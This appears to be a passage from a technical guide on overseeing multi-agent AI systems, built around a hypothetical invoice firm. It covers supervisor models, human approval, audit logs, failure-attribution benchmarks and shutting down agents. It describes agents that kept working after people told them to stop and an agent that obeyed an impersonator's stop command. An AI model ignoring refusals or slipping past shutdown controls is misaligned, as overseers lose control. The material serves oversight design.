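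The figure may also differ for invoices. A Helm question has only three wrong answers, while an amount can be wrong in thousands of ways, so two random errors would almost never match. But both models read the same document, and a smudge could lead them to the same wrong amount. The models in the study are also older than the ones a firm would use now.

In the same study, a model graded other models' answers by comparing them with its own. It overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it gave credit for errors it shared. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were wrong. A firm that has a small model review a large one to save money should therefore expect the small model to reject some good work.

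A checker may also agree with a worker just because it has seen the worker's answer. Reid and colleagues say that training makes models agreeable, and recommend hiding other agents' answers until each has given its own. The reviewer should therefore read the amount on the invoice before it sees the reader's figure. Reid and colleagues also recommend mixing models, but note that in the AI Village, agents from several companies still searched for contacts that o3 had invented.

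Orders, delivery notes and bank statements don't have this problem because no language model produced them. A second model is most useful where no such record exists, for example when deciding whether a letter promises the supplier something the firm didn't agree to.

### How often supervisors catch errors

Experiments on supervision give mixed results. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, studied systems in which one agent plans, a second carries out the plan and a third criticises the result. He measured how often later agents fixed earlier errors and how often they spoiled correct work. The quality of planning was fairly steady, but the quality of criticism varied widely. According to Reid and colleagues' summary, a flawed plan was the best predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.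 Structured handoffs markedly improved accuracy.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested supervisors on work much like the invoice firm's, in a simulated online retailer where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and adjust stock. Five models each watched 87 recorded runs, of which 62 were going to fail. The supervisor could allow or replace any irreversible action before it happened, but could intervene only once per run and didn't know how the run would end. The software then restored the situation, put in the supervisor's action and let the original worker carry on, repeating this five times. It did the same with the worker's own action, so that the supervisor got no credit for recoveries that would have happened anyway. The supervisor lost five points for each intervention, to discourage needless interruptions.

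The two best supervisors were statistically indistinguishable, and one of them was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model. The weakest was GPT-6.1 Sol, although it was among the best at diagnosing failed runs afterwards. On the same runs, it scored 14.5 points lower at preventing failures than at explaining them. The test itself causes part of this gap, because a live supervisor can't act at every step and doesn't know that the run will fail. But the other supervisors worked under the same limits and had smaller gaps. Skill at explaining past failures is therefore not a good reason for a firm to choose a supervisor.

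These runs differ from real office work in important ways. Most of them failed, and the workers were deliberately small models. One worker produced 18 of the 25 successful runs and none of the failures, so its style could have revealed that a run had succeeded.

Catching an error also doesn't repair it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) measured how many chains of programming tasks an agent completed with and without supervision.

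| Worker | No supervisor | Perfect supervisor | Largest loss when false alarms were added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 60% | 14 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 64% | 11 points |

Even with a supervisor that made no mistakes, more than a third of the chains remained incomplete. In one setting with false alarms, GPT-5.6 Sol repaired its work after only 14 of 57 correct warnings. False alarms then cancelled most of the benefit. When a supervisor wrongly said the work was faulty, the model almost always changed something, and in about 1.5% of these rounds it broke work that had been fine. Each setting had only 100 chains, so the exact losses are uncertain.

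In the invoice system, a false alarm sent to a clerk wastes a few minutes, but one sent back to a worker can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The supervisor should therefore return work only with a specific discrepancy, such as "your draft is for £4,800 and order 2041 is for £480", and never just ask the matcher to look again.

Model judges can't dependably measure how often agents' reports rely on invalid evidence. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents analytical projects with points where they should have stopped because their evidence was invalid. Human experts estimated that the agents' reports relied on the invalid evidence at 47% of these points, with a margin from 31% to 61%. Three language models that read the reports agreed only moderately with the experts and disagreed with each other about the rate.

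### How many workers one supervisor can oversee

Span of control is the number of workers one manager can manage effectively. Tomašev and colleagues take the idea from research on human organisations, where the right number depends on the goal and the type of work. The number is smaller for sensitive tasks, which justify closer and more expensive oversight. Their paper applies the idea to people who oversee agents and to supervisor agents, whose processing capacity is also limited, but gives no ratio of workers to supervisors.

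The number of reports a supervisor agent must read at once probably matters more than the number of workers. The invoice firm has only four workers, but they return 1,600 reports a day. If the supervisor handled the whole day in one conversation, early reports would be followed by hundreds of others, and models become less reliable over long contexts. If it starts a new conversation for each invoice, it only has to read four reports at a time. Ordinary software can add up the day's payments.

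A worker that passes on part of its job acts as an intermediate supervisor. For example, the payer might use an outside currency service and sign a report on the service's work. Tomašev and colleagues would have the supervisor check the payer's own work first, then use the signed report to check that the payer properly verified the service's work. The payer is responsible for everything it took on, including the part it passed to the service. Contracts would determine who holds that responsibility between companies, while inside the invoice firm it falls on the owners named in the responsibility table.

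If the payer catches 90% of the service's errors, the supervisor can verify every signature and still accept the remaining 10%. Each signed report should therefore cite the underlying record, such as the receipt for a currency conversion, so that the supervisor can open a sample of the records. If the supervisor lacks the access or expertise to judge them, an outside auditor can inspect them instead.

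### A formal model of monitoring a team

*Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, an economics paper in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, asks how large a team should be when its designer can't observe each agent's effort. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, assumes n identical agents. Each chooses how much effort e to spend on the job, and the designer sees only a noisy total:

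y = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ + noise

The variance of the noise is G(n)σ². Here σ² measures how uncertain the measurement is, and G(n) rises faster than the number of agents, so a team twice the size is more than twice as noisy. Each agent receives a fixed payment plus a share of y, dislikes risk to a degree r, and faces effort costs that rise with c. The more noise there is, the more the designer has to pay agents to accept the risk. The best team size solves:

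n × G′(n) − G(n) = 1 ÷ (r × c × σ²)

where G′(n) is the rate at which G grows. If G(n) is proportional to n², quadrupling σ² halves the best team size, from eight agents to four, for example. The best share of y to offer each agent doesn't change. When performance becomes harder to measure, the designer should thus shrink the team and leave the rewards alone. This exact result holds only if G is a power of n, but in the general case adjusting the team size still softens the effect on rewards.

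Ray then adds a supervisor that can reduce the noise by spending resources m on monitoring, at a cost of k per unit. The variance becomes G(n)σ² ÷ m. The supervisor also receives a share of y, called β, so it monitors in order to make its own income steadier:

m = β × σ × √(r × G(n) ÷ 2k)

With G(n) proportional to n² and β fixed, doubling the team doubles the supervisor's monitoring, but the noise still doubles, so the supervisor knows less about the team's performance. Ray also finds that pairing the best supervisors with the best workers is efficient.

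Few of these assumptions fit the invoice firm. The payer doesn't earn anything or choose how hard to work, and the workers differ because the design deliberately gives them unequal access. Ray acknowledges that identical agents are a simplification and leaves empirical tests to later work. The advice on pairing would also mislead the firm, which should put its best supervision where errors do the most harm, however good the worker is. The lesson about size still applies, though less precisely. If the firm can't measure what its present workers do, adding more will make the problem worse, and a busier supervisor won't fully make up for it.

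### What goes to a person

Whether a person should review an action before it happens depends on how much harm it could do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the system has handled something like it before. After a failure, Tomašev and colleagues would let software reassign the job automatically if the firm can undo the action, but would have the system stop or call a person if it can't and the stakes are high. Reid and colleagues would leave low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and include novel actions among those a person must review.

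| Case at the invoice firm | Harm | Can the firm undo it? | New? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A draft entry doesn't match the order | Low | Yes | No | Software rejects it and names the difference |
| £480 to a regular supplier, all records match | Low | Sometimes | No | Software releases it |
| £4,800 to a regular supplier, all records match | High | Sometimes | No | Software releases it and a clerk reviews a sample |
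| £300, the first payment to a new supplier | Low | Sometimes | Yes | A clerk, before payment |
| £4,800, and the delivery note shows half the goods | High | Sometimes | No | The treasurer, before payment |
| A letter that accepts blame for a late payment | High | No | Yes | The supplier relations manager, before it goes out |

Reid and colleagues also list low-confidence actions, but they warn that models often misstate their confidence, so the firm shouldn't rely on the worker's stated confidence. Software can assess novelty from facts such as the number of earlier payments to the account or the date the supplier's bank details last changed.

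The rules have to fit the time people have. Checking every call produces 98 alerts a day, which would take a clerk 4.9 hours at three minutes per decision. Checking only calls with outside effects produces 18, which would take 54 minutes. If the clerk also decides the day's 40 exceptions to the routine, and none of them overlaps with the 18 alerts, the total is 2.9 hours. One clerk could manage that alongside other duties, but not the 98 alerts plus the exceptions, which would take nearly seven hours.

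### Whether approval becomes a formality

Critics argue that human approval soon becomes a formality. If people approve requests by reflex, as NIST warns, the firm's process becomes slower but no safer.

Reid and colleagues describe how this happens. Under automation bias, reviewers come to trust the system's output and stop forming their own view of the task. With decision fatigue, they begin to approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skill to spot errors. Tomašev and colleagues add alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to alerts that are constant and often false. They also warn of the "moral crumple zone", where a person has no real control over the outcome but is there to take the blame. These effects are well known from other kinds of automation. Reid and colleagues give no rate at which people approve agents' harmful actions, so the size of the problem in a system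 like the invoice firm's is unknown.

Sending people fewer and better requests, as the table above attempts, is the usual remedy and it helps, but a clerk with 58 decisions a day can still get tired, so the firm also needs a limit. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and making the system slow down when requests exceed it. If the clerk's limit is 60 and 75 requests arrive, 15 payments wait until tomorrow or go to a second clerk. The delays are unpopular because suppliers complain about late payments, while people complain about a hasty approval only after it goes wrong.

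The firm can also check whether the clerk is reading the requests. A clerk who makes 58 decisions in 20 minutes spends about 21 seconds on each, which is too little time to open an order and a delivery note. A refusal rate near zero is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the agents are reliable or that the clerk has stopped looking. The firm can find out which only by planting errors.

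The approval request should also show the order, the delivery note and the invoice side by side, with the differences marked. If the clerk sees only the payer's summary and a green button, they have nothing to check the summary against. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring deliberate effort in uncertain or unusual cases, such as asking the reviewer to give a reason, and letting routine ones through without interruption. For example, the clerk could have to type the amount from the original invoice before approving the first payment to a new supplier. If clerks had to do this for every request, they would soon do it without thinking.

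Approval is also a useful check only if the person can refuse. In the AI Village, people repeatedly told the agents that the contact list didn't exist, but the agents kept searching until a person stepped in to end it. Software outside the model must therefore enforce a refusal. The clerk should be able to block the payment, hold the supplier's other invoices and pause the payer without anyone's permission. If nobody answers a request, the payment should wait. The clerk's manager also shouldn't count refusals against the clerk, or the clerk won't feel free to refuse.

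The loss of skill is the hardest part of the objection to answer, because it gets worse as the agents improve. A clerk who sees only difficult cases has less and less experience of ordinary ones to compare them with. Reid et al. and Tomašev et al. both suggest leaving people some work that agents could do. If clerks processed ten of the 400 daily invoices from start to finish, they would stay familiar with the job, and the firm could compare their results with the agents'.

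These measures make approval more useful, but it still counts as a safeguard only for as many requests as people can properly read. If the firm wants to handle 4,000 invoices a day with the same clerk, it has to reduce what the agents can do without approval or improve the automatic checks.

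## Finding which worker caused a failure

When a wrong payment gets past both the software and the clerk, someone has to find out which agent and which step caused it. They can only work from what the harnesses recorded at the time, so the builder has to decide before the first failure what the log will contain.

### What each log entry needs

Each entry covers one step, meaning one action by one agent.

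| Field | Example for a payment | What an investigator can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Run | The clerk's run of 14 October | Which entries belong together |
| Step | 8 | In what order things happened |
| Agent instance | Payer, copy 2, with its model version and instructions | Whether one copy had outdated instructions |
| Principal | The clerk who started the run | On whose behalf the agent acted |
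| Permission used | The token's number and the rule that allowed the call | Whether the payer's access was too wide |
| Full input | Everything the model read before it acted | Whether the agent made the mistake or received it |
| Output | What the model wrote | What it passed on |
| Tool arguments and result | The amount sent to the bank, and the bank's reply | Whether the call matches the agent's report |
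| Parent step | 7, the supervisor's assignment | Where the request came from |

Step numbers alone don't show which step caused another, because the agents may work on several invoices at once and the step just before a payment may belong to a different invoice. The parent step links each action to the message that prompted it. *runopsy bench*, a collection of example agent failures, includes such a link in its log format, along with flags for entries that contain a secret or have had text removed.

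Builders can collect most of these fields without changing the agents. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) put a small program between the agents and the language model to copy every request, response and tool result. Their logs have no field for the principal or the permission. Researchers can debug test runs without those two fields, but a firm that has to say who authorised a payment needs them.

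### Making changes to the log visible

A log is tamper-evident if nobody can alter it without leaving a sign. The usual technique is a hash chain. A hash function turns data of any length into a short code, and even a tiny change to the data gives a different code. The logging software computes each entry's code from the entry and the code before it:

codeₖ = hash(codeₖ₋₁, entryₖ)

If someone later changes £4,800 to £480 in entry 8, the stored code for entry 8 no longer matches. But they could recompute that code and every later one, or delete the end of the log, so the chain is little use if one person controls all of it. The firm should send the latest code and the number of entries to the internal auditor, say every hour. The auditor can then detect any later change to the entries up to that point.

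A hash chain can't prove that an entry was true when the harness wrote it, or that the harness recorded every step. To check either, the firm still needs independent records such as the bank statement. The chain should also cover the monitors' alerts, so that removing one is detectable. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, point out that someone could use a failure detector that needs little compute to find bad runs and quietly drop them.

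### The privacy cost of a complete log

The invoice firm divided access so that no agent would have all three of suppliers' mail, the ledger and a way to send things out. The complete log brings the mail and the ledger back together, so anyone who can read it has the read access of all the workers. If an agent that reads the log to diagnose failures could also send mail, it would have the combination of access that the firm meant to prevent. Like a monitor, such an agent should only be able to report.

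Leaving inputs out of the logs would solve much of the privacy problem, but it would make failures harder to trace. When Chen and colleagues removed inputs from otherwise complete logs, software found the step that caused the failure in 19% of cases, down from 30%.

Keeping the workers' inputs and restricting who can open them is better than discarding them. Each worker's inputs and outputs can go into a separate store, while a shared index holds only the run, step, agent and parent. An investigator then asks for the contents of one run, and the firm records that request too. The log should contain an access token's number but never the token itself.

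Naagarajan and Streif note that monitoring real users' logs would bring in data-protection duties, including respecting rights to access and deletion. If the hash chain covers an email's text directly, the chain can't be checked from that point on once the email is deleted. The chain should instead contain a code for the text, computed with a secret key for that entry. If the code were computed without a key, someone could guess a short text, such as an amount, and test the guess against the code. The firm can then delete the text and the key while keeping the chain intact.

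### The responsible agent and the decisive step

Research on failure attribution aims to identify the one step and the one agent responsible for a failure. Under the most common definition, also used in *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), an error is decisive if correcting it would have made the failed run succeed. This test keeps everything before the error the same and lets the later steps adjust to the correction. If several errors qualify, the earliest is the decisive step, and the agent that took it is the responsible one.

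Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable:

t* = the smallest t for which every feasible continuation after step t fails

Chen and colleagues' definition can identify a different step from the common definition, because a mistake doesn't make failure inevitable if another agent can still catch it. Suppose a worker invents a fact at step 5 and a verifier, whose job is to detect such errors, lets it through at step 7. Under the common definition, the decisive step is 5. Chen and colleagues choose step 7 and hold the verifier responsible, because the run was recoverable until the verifier missed the error.

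That rule affects supervisors because they often have to review what workers return. If a supervisor is told to "make sure everything is correct", nearly every recoverable error becomes the supervisor's failure, and the finding no longer helps identify which worker to repair. The builder should write each checking duty narrowly, such as "compare the payment total with the number of invoices".

In a system with unequal access, the rule should also count an agent as a verifier only if it could see the evidence, a condition that Chen and colleagues don't state. The invoice supervisor can't look up orders, so blaming it for missing a mismatch between an invoice and an order would be unfair. Blaming the verifier also doesn't fix the worker that made the original mistake, so the investigation should record both the worker's mistake and the verifier's failure to catch it.

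### How well software finds them

TraceElephant, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues released in April 2026, contains 220 failed runs from three systems. Captain-Agent assembles a new team for each task, Magentic-One has a supervisor with a fixed set of workers, and SWE-Agent is a single programming agent whose planning and tool-using parts count as separate components. Experts labelled the responsible component and the decisive step in each run.

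The default method is an agent that looks through the log and opens the fields it wants before giving a verdict.

| What the log contained | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| No configuration or system design | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Even with everything in the log and the correct answer to the task, which an investigator often lacks, the method chose the wrong step more than two times in three. Without the answer, its accuracy fell to 59.1% for the agent and 26.1% for the step. When the method had the answer and could rerun parts of the failed task, step accuracy rose only to 33.3%. The models in these tests, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, are no longer current.

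In Magentic-One, the system most like the invoice firm's, early mistakes were the hardest to locate. The method found 8% of the decisive steps that fell in the first third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan or a bad assignment may do no visible harm until much later. Most of Magentic-One's mistakes were in the early steps, where the method did worst.

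### Scores on Who&When and its successor

Most work in this field builds on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs, 126 from automatically assembled teams and 58 from a hand-built system with longer runs. The first reported accuracies for identifying the step that caused the failure were 25.5% on the automatic runs and 8.8% on the hand-built ones. The task is hard partly because the logs contain the agents' outputs but not their inputs. Chen and colleagues judge that in at least 21% of the cases, a developer couldn't reliably tell from such a log what went wrong.

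*Who&When Pro* (2026) creates labelled failures by replaying the start of a successful run exactly, injecting an error at a chosen point and letting the run continue to failure. The label is reliable because the step that contains the injected error is already known. This method produced 12,326 failed runs.

The best scores have risen considerably. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked current models, including Claude Opus 5, to name the step that caused the failure. In *Defa*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) introduced DeFA, a method that maps how each step used earlier ones, marks suspicious steps and traces their effects before choosing one. Guo and colleagues' method, BLADE, checks whether the receiving agent used the information properly at selected handoffs.

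| Test | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatic runs | Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Who&When, automatic runs | BLADE | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Who&When, hand-built runs | Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Who&When, hand-built runs | BLADE | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Who&When, all runs | DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Pro, 300 text runs | DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% |
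| Pro, Magentic-One runs | BLADE | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| Pro, runs where agents debate | BLADE | 59.2% | 56.6% |

Small differences between these rows mean little, because the methods were tested with different underlying models and on different runs. Zheng and colleagues' percentages for the hand-built runs are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that they tested on only 28 of them. If so, one more correct answer would have raised a score by 3.6 points. A method trained for this task may do better still. *RECAST* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its trained method beat the strongest rival by 5.65 points on the automatic runs and 9.19 on the hand-built ones.

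The gap between natural and injected errors is much larger. The label on an injected error is certain, but the error may stand out more from the steps around it than an agent's own mistake would. Guo and colleagues also found that in 636 of 811 Magentic-One runs, the injected step could be identified just by comparing two fields in the log. They removed such fields before testing. A firm considering a product with a high score on *Who&When Pro* should ask whether the product's maker did the same.

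Zheng and colleagues also found that models hold more information about the failure than they show in their answers. They tested a small open model, Qwen 7B, on finding the step that caused the failure in the automatic runs. The best of three prompting methods was right 14.3% of the time, while a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity was right 47.6% of the time. Such classifiers could lead to better tools, but only for firms that run their own models, since firms usually can't access the internal activity of a model they rent.

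### Rules that never read the log

Always naming the last step as the cause of a failure can score well on some test sets. Naagarajan and Streif tried this rule on failures from τ-bench, where agents serve simulated airline and shop customers. On three groups of runs, it was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, more often than any attribution method they tested on those runs.

The way failures were labeled explains most of this. In these groups, the agent had usually given up and handed the customer over to a person. No particular step made the goal unreachable, so by convention the label went on the step where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. Replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step in only 11.1% of one model's 596 failures. When Naagarajan and Streif scored only failures with a confirmed step, the rule did little better than chance.

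Position matters less on Who&When. Always naming the first step is right 15.9% of the time on the automatic runs, and always naming the last is right about 12% of the time on the hand-built ones. The benchmark's own best result on the hand-built runs was 8.8%, which is worse than naming the last step without reading the run. Several later systems score well above these rules, with up to 51.6% on the automatic runs, so the better scores reflect real skill. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting every score as the gain over the best positional rule.

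The invoice firm can apply the same test before it buys a tool. It could take 30 failures that people have already investigated and count how often the tool identifies the right step. Then it could count how often the payer's last step was the right one. If the two counts are close, the tool is little better than always blaming that step.

### Whether there is a single decisive step

Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that it is a mistake to look for a single step that caused a failure. They gave 289 failed runs to three experts, who independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. All three experts marked only 16.2% of the steps that any of them marked, and 56.1% were marked by just one expert. The experts had different ideas of what a good run should look like. One might expect an agent to search the web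 first, while another would accept an attempt to solve the problem with code.

On this view, models look bad at attribution partly because benchmarks accept only one answer. In and colleagues instead scored how well a model's ranking of suspect steps matched the experts' combined ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on the short runs and 0.44 on the long ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random guessing. Both scores are well above chance, but the model's rankings on long runs were still far from the experts'.

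Chen and colleagues' experts agreed with each other much more than In and colleagues' experts did. Before discussing any cases, they scored 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But they were looking for one step under a stated rule, including the rule about verifiers, whereas In and colleagues deliberately gave their experts no guidance. People can agree fairly well on the decisive step once they share a definition of "decisive", but they often disagree without one.

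Some failures, however, have no decisive step for a rule to identify. Naagarajan and Streif found that replay could confirm such a step in 0% to 87.4% of failures across the agents and tasks they examined. A firm should therefore choose its rule before it needs one, allow "no decisive step" as a finding, and record the contributing steps in every case.

### A wrong payment in ten steps

Suppose a supplier sent invoice 611 for £480 and the firm paid £4,800, before it began comparing every payment with its order. The trace leaves out routine lookups.

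| Step | Parent | Agent | What it received | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Supervisor | The clerk's request | Asked the reader for invoice 611 |
| 2 | 1 | Reader | The assignment | Opened the email |
| 3 | 2 | Reader | An invoice for £480.00 | Reported £4,800 on order 2093 |
| 4 | 3 | Supervisor | The reader's report | Asked the matcher to compare £4,800 with order 2093 |
| 5 | 4 | Matcher | The assignment | Looked up order 2093 |
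| 6 | 5 | Matcher | An order for £480 and an assignment for £4,800 | Drafted an entry for £4,800 and reported a match |
| 7 | 6 | Supervisor | The matcher's report | Told the payer to pay £4,800 |
| 8 | 7 | Payer | The assignment | Paid £4,800 |
| 9 | 8 | Supervisor | The payer's report | Asked the correspondent to confirm the payment |
| 10 | 9 | Correspondent | The assignment | Wrote to the supplier confirming £4,800 |

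The supplier phones to say it was paid ten times what it was owed. The treasurer compares the bank statement with the order, sees that the payer sent £4,800 for a £480 order, and concludes that the payer made a mistake. If the firm had saved only the agents' outputs, it would be hard to trace the error further. Every amount in the outputs from step 3 onwards is £4,800, and the log would not show whether the reader misread the invoice or the supplier billed that sum.

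The treasurer can use the full log to follow the parent steps back from the payment. At each handoff, it helps to check, as in Guo and colleagues' method, whether the agent introduced, passed on or repaired an error.

At step 8, the payer paid the amount its assignment specified. It has no access to orders or mail, so it could not detect the error and passed it on. The supervisor did the same at steps 7 and 4. At step 6, the matcher's job was to compare the two figures, and it had access to both, but it reported a match. The error entered the run at step 3, when the reader received £480.00 and reported £4,800.

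Under the common definition, step 3 is decisive and the reader is responsible, because a correct amount there would have led to a correct payment. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, step 6 is decisive and the matcher is responsible, because it should have caught an error that the firm could still have corrected at no cost. If the supervisor had been able to look up orders and had been instructed to compare them with the draft, responsibility would have moved to step 7.

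The firm can test this by replaying the run with simulated bank and mail tools. It would rerun the trace from step 4 with the reader's amount corrected, and separately from step 7 with the matcher reporting a mismatch. Model outputs vary from run to run, so it should repeat each test perhaps ten times. If the wrong payment disappears every time in both tests, either correction would have been enough, and the firm can't use the replay to choose between them.

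A refusal at step 8 would also have stopped the payment, so someone replaying the run carelessly could still blame the payer. Deng and colleagues guard against this by checking whether the agent had a feasible correct alternative at that point. The payer had none, because nothing it could read contradicted its assignment.

Given this finding, the firm should add a second reading of the total to the reader's step and have software do the matcher's comparison. Adding instructions to the payer would achieve nothing. As the payer's owner, the treasurer still has to recover the £4,320.

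### What to use automated attribution for

If the firm used a tool as accurate as TraceElephant's default method on 20 failed runs a month, the tool would identify the wrong step in 14 of them. At DeFA's 52.7% accuracy, it would still be wrong in nine or ten. Nobody should be held responsible for a loss on that evidence alone.

The tool can still help an investigator choose where to start reading. DeFA's choice was within three steps of the labelled step in 71.7% of the Who&When runs. Reading only the seven steps around the tool's choice saves a lot of reading in a 30-step run, but almost none in the ten-step invoice trace. Each long run took In and colleagues' experts about 31 minutes, so a good starting point is worth having. In the same study, combining models from different companies gave better rankings than running one model several times, and a ranked list of suspects suits an investigator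 better than a single name.

Tools that can check facts may do better than tools that only read. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a system that decides whether a programming task failed because of the agent or because of a defect in the task. When the system could run code and tests, its agreement with people was 0.833 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.929 between people. Deciding this is easier than identifying which of 30 steps caused a failure. Weaker models also tended to attribute failures to the task and produce plausible defences of the agent, so a convincing explanation doesn't show that the verdict is correct. An invoice firm's tool could reopen the email and the order, and report where each figure first changed.

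Counting verdicts over several months can show where errors cluster, but the tool's own errors don't cancel out. If it finds late mistakes far more often than early ones, as on Magentic-One, the counts will probably overstate the mistakes of the payer and the correspondent and understate those of the supervisor and the reader. The firm should check a random sample of the verdicts by hand before it redesigns a worker because of them.

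A person should decide who or what was responsible after reading the records of the steps concerned. The owner of any worker the tool identifies should see the same records and be able to dispute the finding. The investigator must also be free to reject every worker on the list, because these methods always select a step, even when every worker followed its instructions, as with the payment for goods that hadn't arrived.

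## Stopping workers and testing the limits and checks

A clerk who closes the supervisor's window because the day's payments look wrong may not stop the workers. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a design, suited to long jobs, in which a background program owns every agent's session, so the supervisor and its workers keep running after the person who started them disconnects. Messages to an idle worker wait in a queue until it becomes active again.

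### Why a stop can leave work running

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists the signs that people take as proof that an agent has stopped, and what each sign does not prove.

| What the operator sees | What it proves | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The system accepted the cancellation | It received the request and may have acted on it | A payment already prepared goes through |
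| The process has exited | That one program has stopped | A queued message starts the job elsewhere |
| The server has revoked the token | That token no longer works | A token derived from it still works |

All three can be true at once while a payment is on its way, because another service accepted the message before the stop.

Agent frameworks have a similar gap. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK, using small scripted programs with no model. In every framework, at least one set-up let a tool's action take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. The result depended on details few operators would know. In three Python frameworks, cancellation worked if the tool ran in the framework's own event loop but failed if it ran on a separate thread. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, it failed either way.

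Pausing for approval was also unreliable. Five of the frameworks can pause for a person to approve an action, but in all five the pause held back only that action. Another action in the same step went ahead, so a rejection came too late to prevent it. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with live models. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models took such actions one at a time and the problem didn't appear.

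Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that checks every action and blocks any from a cancelled run. It prevented all the failures found in the tests and added about a millisecond per action. The invoice firm's enforcement points can do the same if they check at each call whether the run is still active.

### Reaching every worker

The most direct remedy is for the supervisor to send its workers a stop signal, which they pass on to any workers they started. Reid and colleagues call this recursive shutdown. A crashed supervisor can't send the signal, so the software that starts the workers should send it and keep a list of which agent started which. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) would extend that list to work delegated to agents elsewhere.

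The right to stop a worker should be limited. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, propose that by default only a worker's direct parent or the main supervisor may stop it. A misleading email then can't cause the worker that reads it to stop the worker that makes payments. People who have this right must prove who they are. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, recounts a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's, and the agent obeyed him, shut itself down and deleted its files. Stop commands should therefore go to the harness, which can check a login, and never to the model as text.

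A stop signal can get lost, so the firm also needs limits that work without one. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests having credentials expire after five minutes, so that an orphaned worker soon loses its access. The invoice system makes ten calls a minute, so five minutes still allows about 50 calls, eight of them payments or letters. Shorter lifetimes reduce that number but add delay, because agents have to renew their credentials more often.

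Workers should have a time limit too. If an invoice normally takes two minutes, the harness can shut down any worker still running after 15. A cap on the number of workers limits the damage they can do before then. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents that run on small models, allows three levels of workers and five at once by default. A builder should check whether a framework's limit applies to the whole system or to each parent, because five workers under each parent would make 155 over three levels. EffGen also retries failed workers by default, so the builder should make sure it doesn't treat a stopped worker as a failed one and restart it.

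### Responding to a suspect worker

Suppose a monitor reports at 10:04 that copy 2 of the payer has tried four different amounts for invoice 702. The firm should respond in this order:

1. Block new actions. The enforcement points refuse every call from copy 2, whether or not its process responds to a stop signal.
2. Revoke its credentials and all those derived from them. Otherwise, an outside currency service that copy 2 hired could continue on its authority.
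3. Preserve the trace. Software copies the worker's inputs, pending assignments and recent calls to a store that no agent can write to. Only then does anyone shut the process down.
4. Undo what can be undone. The clerk deletes wrong draft entries, and the treasurer asks the bank to return wrong payments.
5. Tell the owner what happened, what the firm has reversed and what remains.

Blocking comes first because it works at the point where the harm would occur. In a few scripted tests by Zhu and Wang, a scheduled action still went through after it was cancelled, and also after the system withdrew the authority behind it. It was stopped only when the tool also refused it. Tracing comes before repair because deleting a draft entry also removes evidence.

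The owner comes last only because blocking a worker should not wait for the owner's agreement. An automatic alert can go out at 10:04, and it must if the treasurer is the one who phones the bank. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns responsibility for reversing an agent's effects to whoever controls the agent's environment, which may be an outside company if the firm rents its payer.

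A weak suspicion doesn't justify all five steps. The Singapore document describes responses that range from slowing an agent down, to pausing and isolating it, to shutting it down. Blocking copy 2 for ten minutes while a clerk checks invoice 702 delays a few payments, and the firm can lift the block at once if the alert was false.

Stopping a worker that several supervisors share takes more care. If the correspondent also writes letters for a sales supervisor, and the invoice supervisor is under suspicion, the firm should withdraw only the authority that came from the invoice supervisor. *VERA* (2026) deals with withdrawing one grant of authority while leaving the others in place. If the correspondent itself is suspect, all its work has to stop.

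The firm also has to decide what happens to tasks that were waiting for the stopped worker. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), a supervisor can cancel one worker and keep its record for audit, but by default the tasks that depended on that worker go ahead with a "cancelled" marker in place of its result. If the invoice system did this with the matcher, the supervisor could send the payer an invoice that had not been compared with its order. An enforcement point that requires a matching draft entry would refuse the payment.

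### Actions already under way

When the block takes effect, copy 2 may have payments at several stages.

| State of the payment | What the firm can do |
|---|---|
| Assigned but not sent | Withdraw the assignment |
| Waiting at the bank for the 2pm batch | Cancel it at the bank, since revoking the token no longer helps |
| Sent, with no reply | Look it up at the bank before anyone tries again |
| Completed | Ask the bank to recall it |

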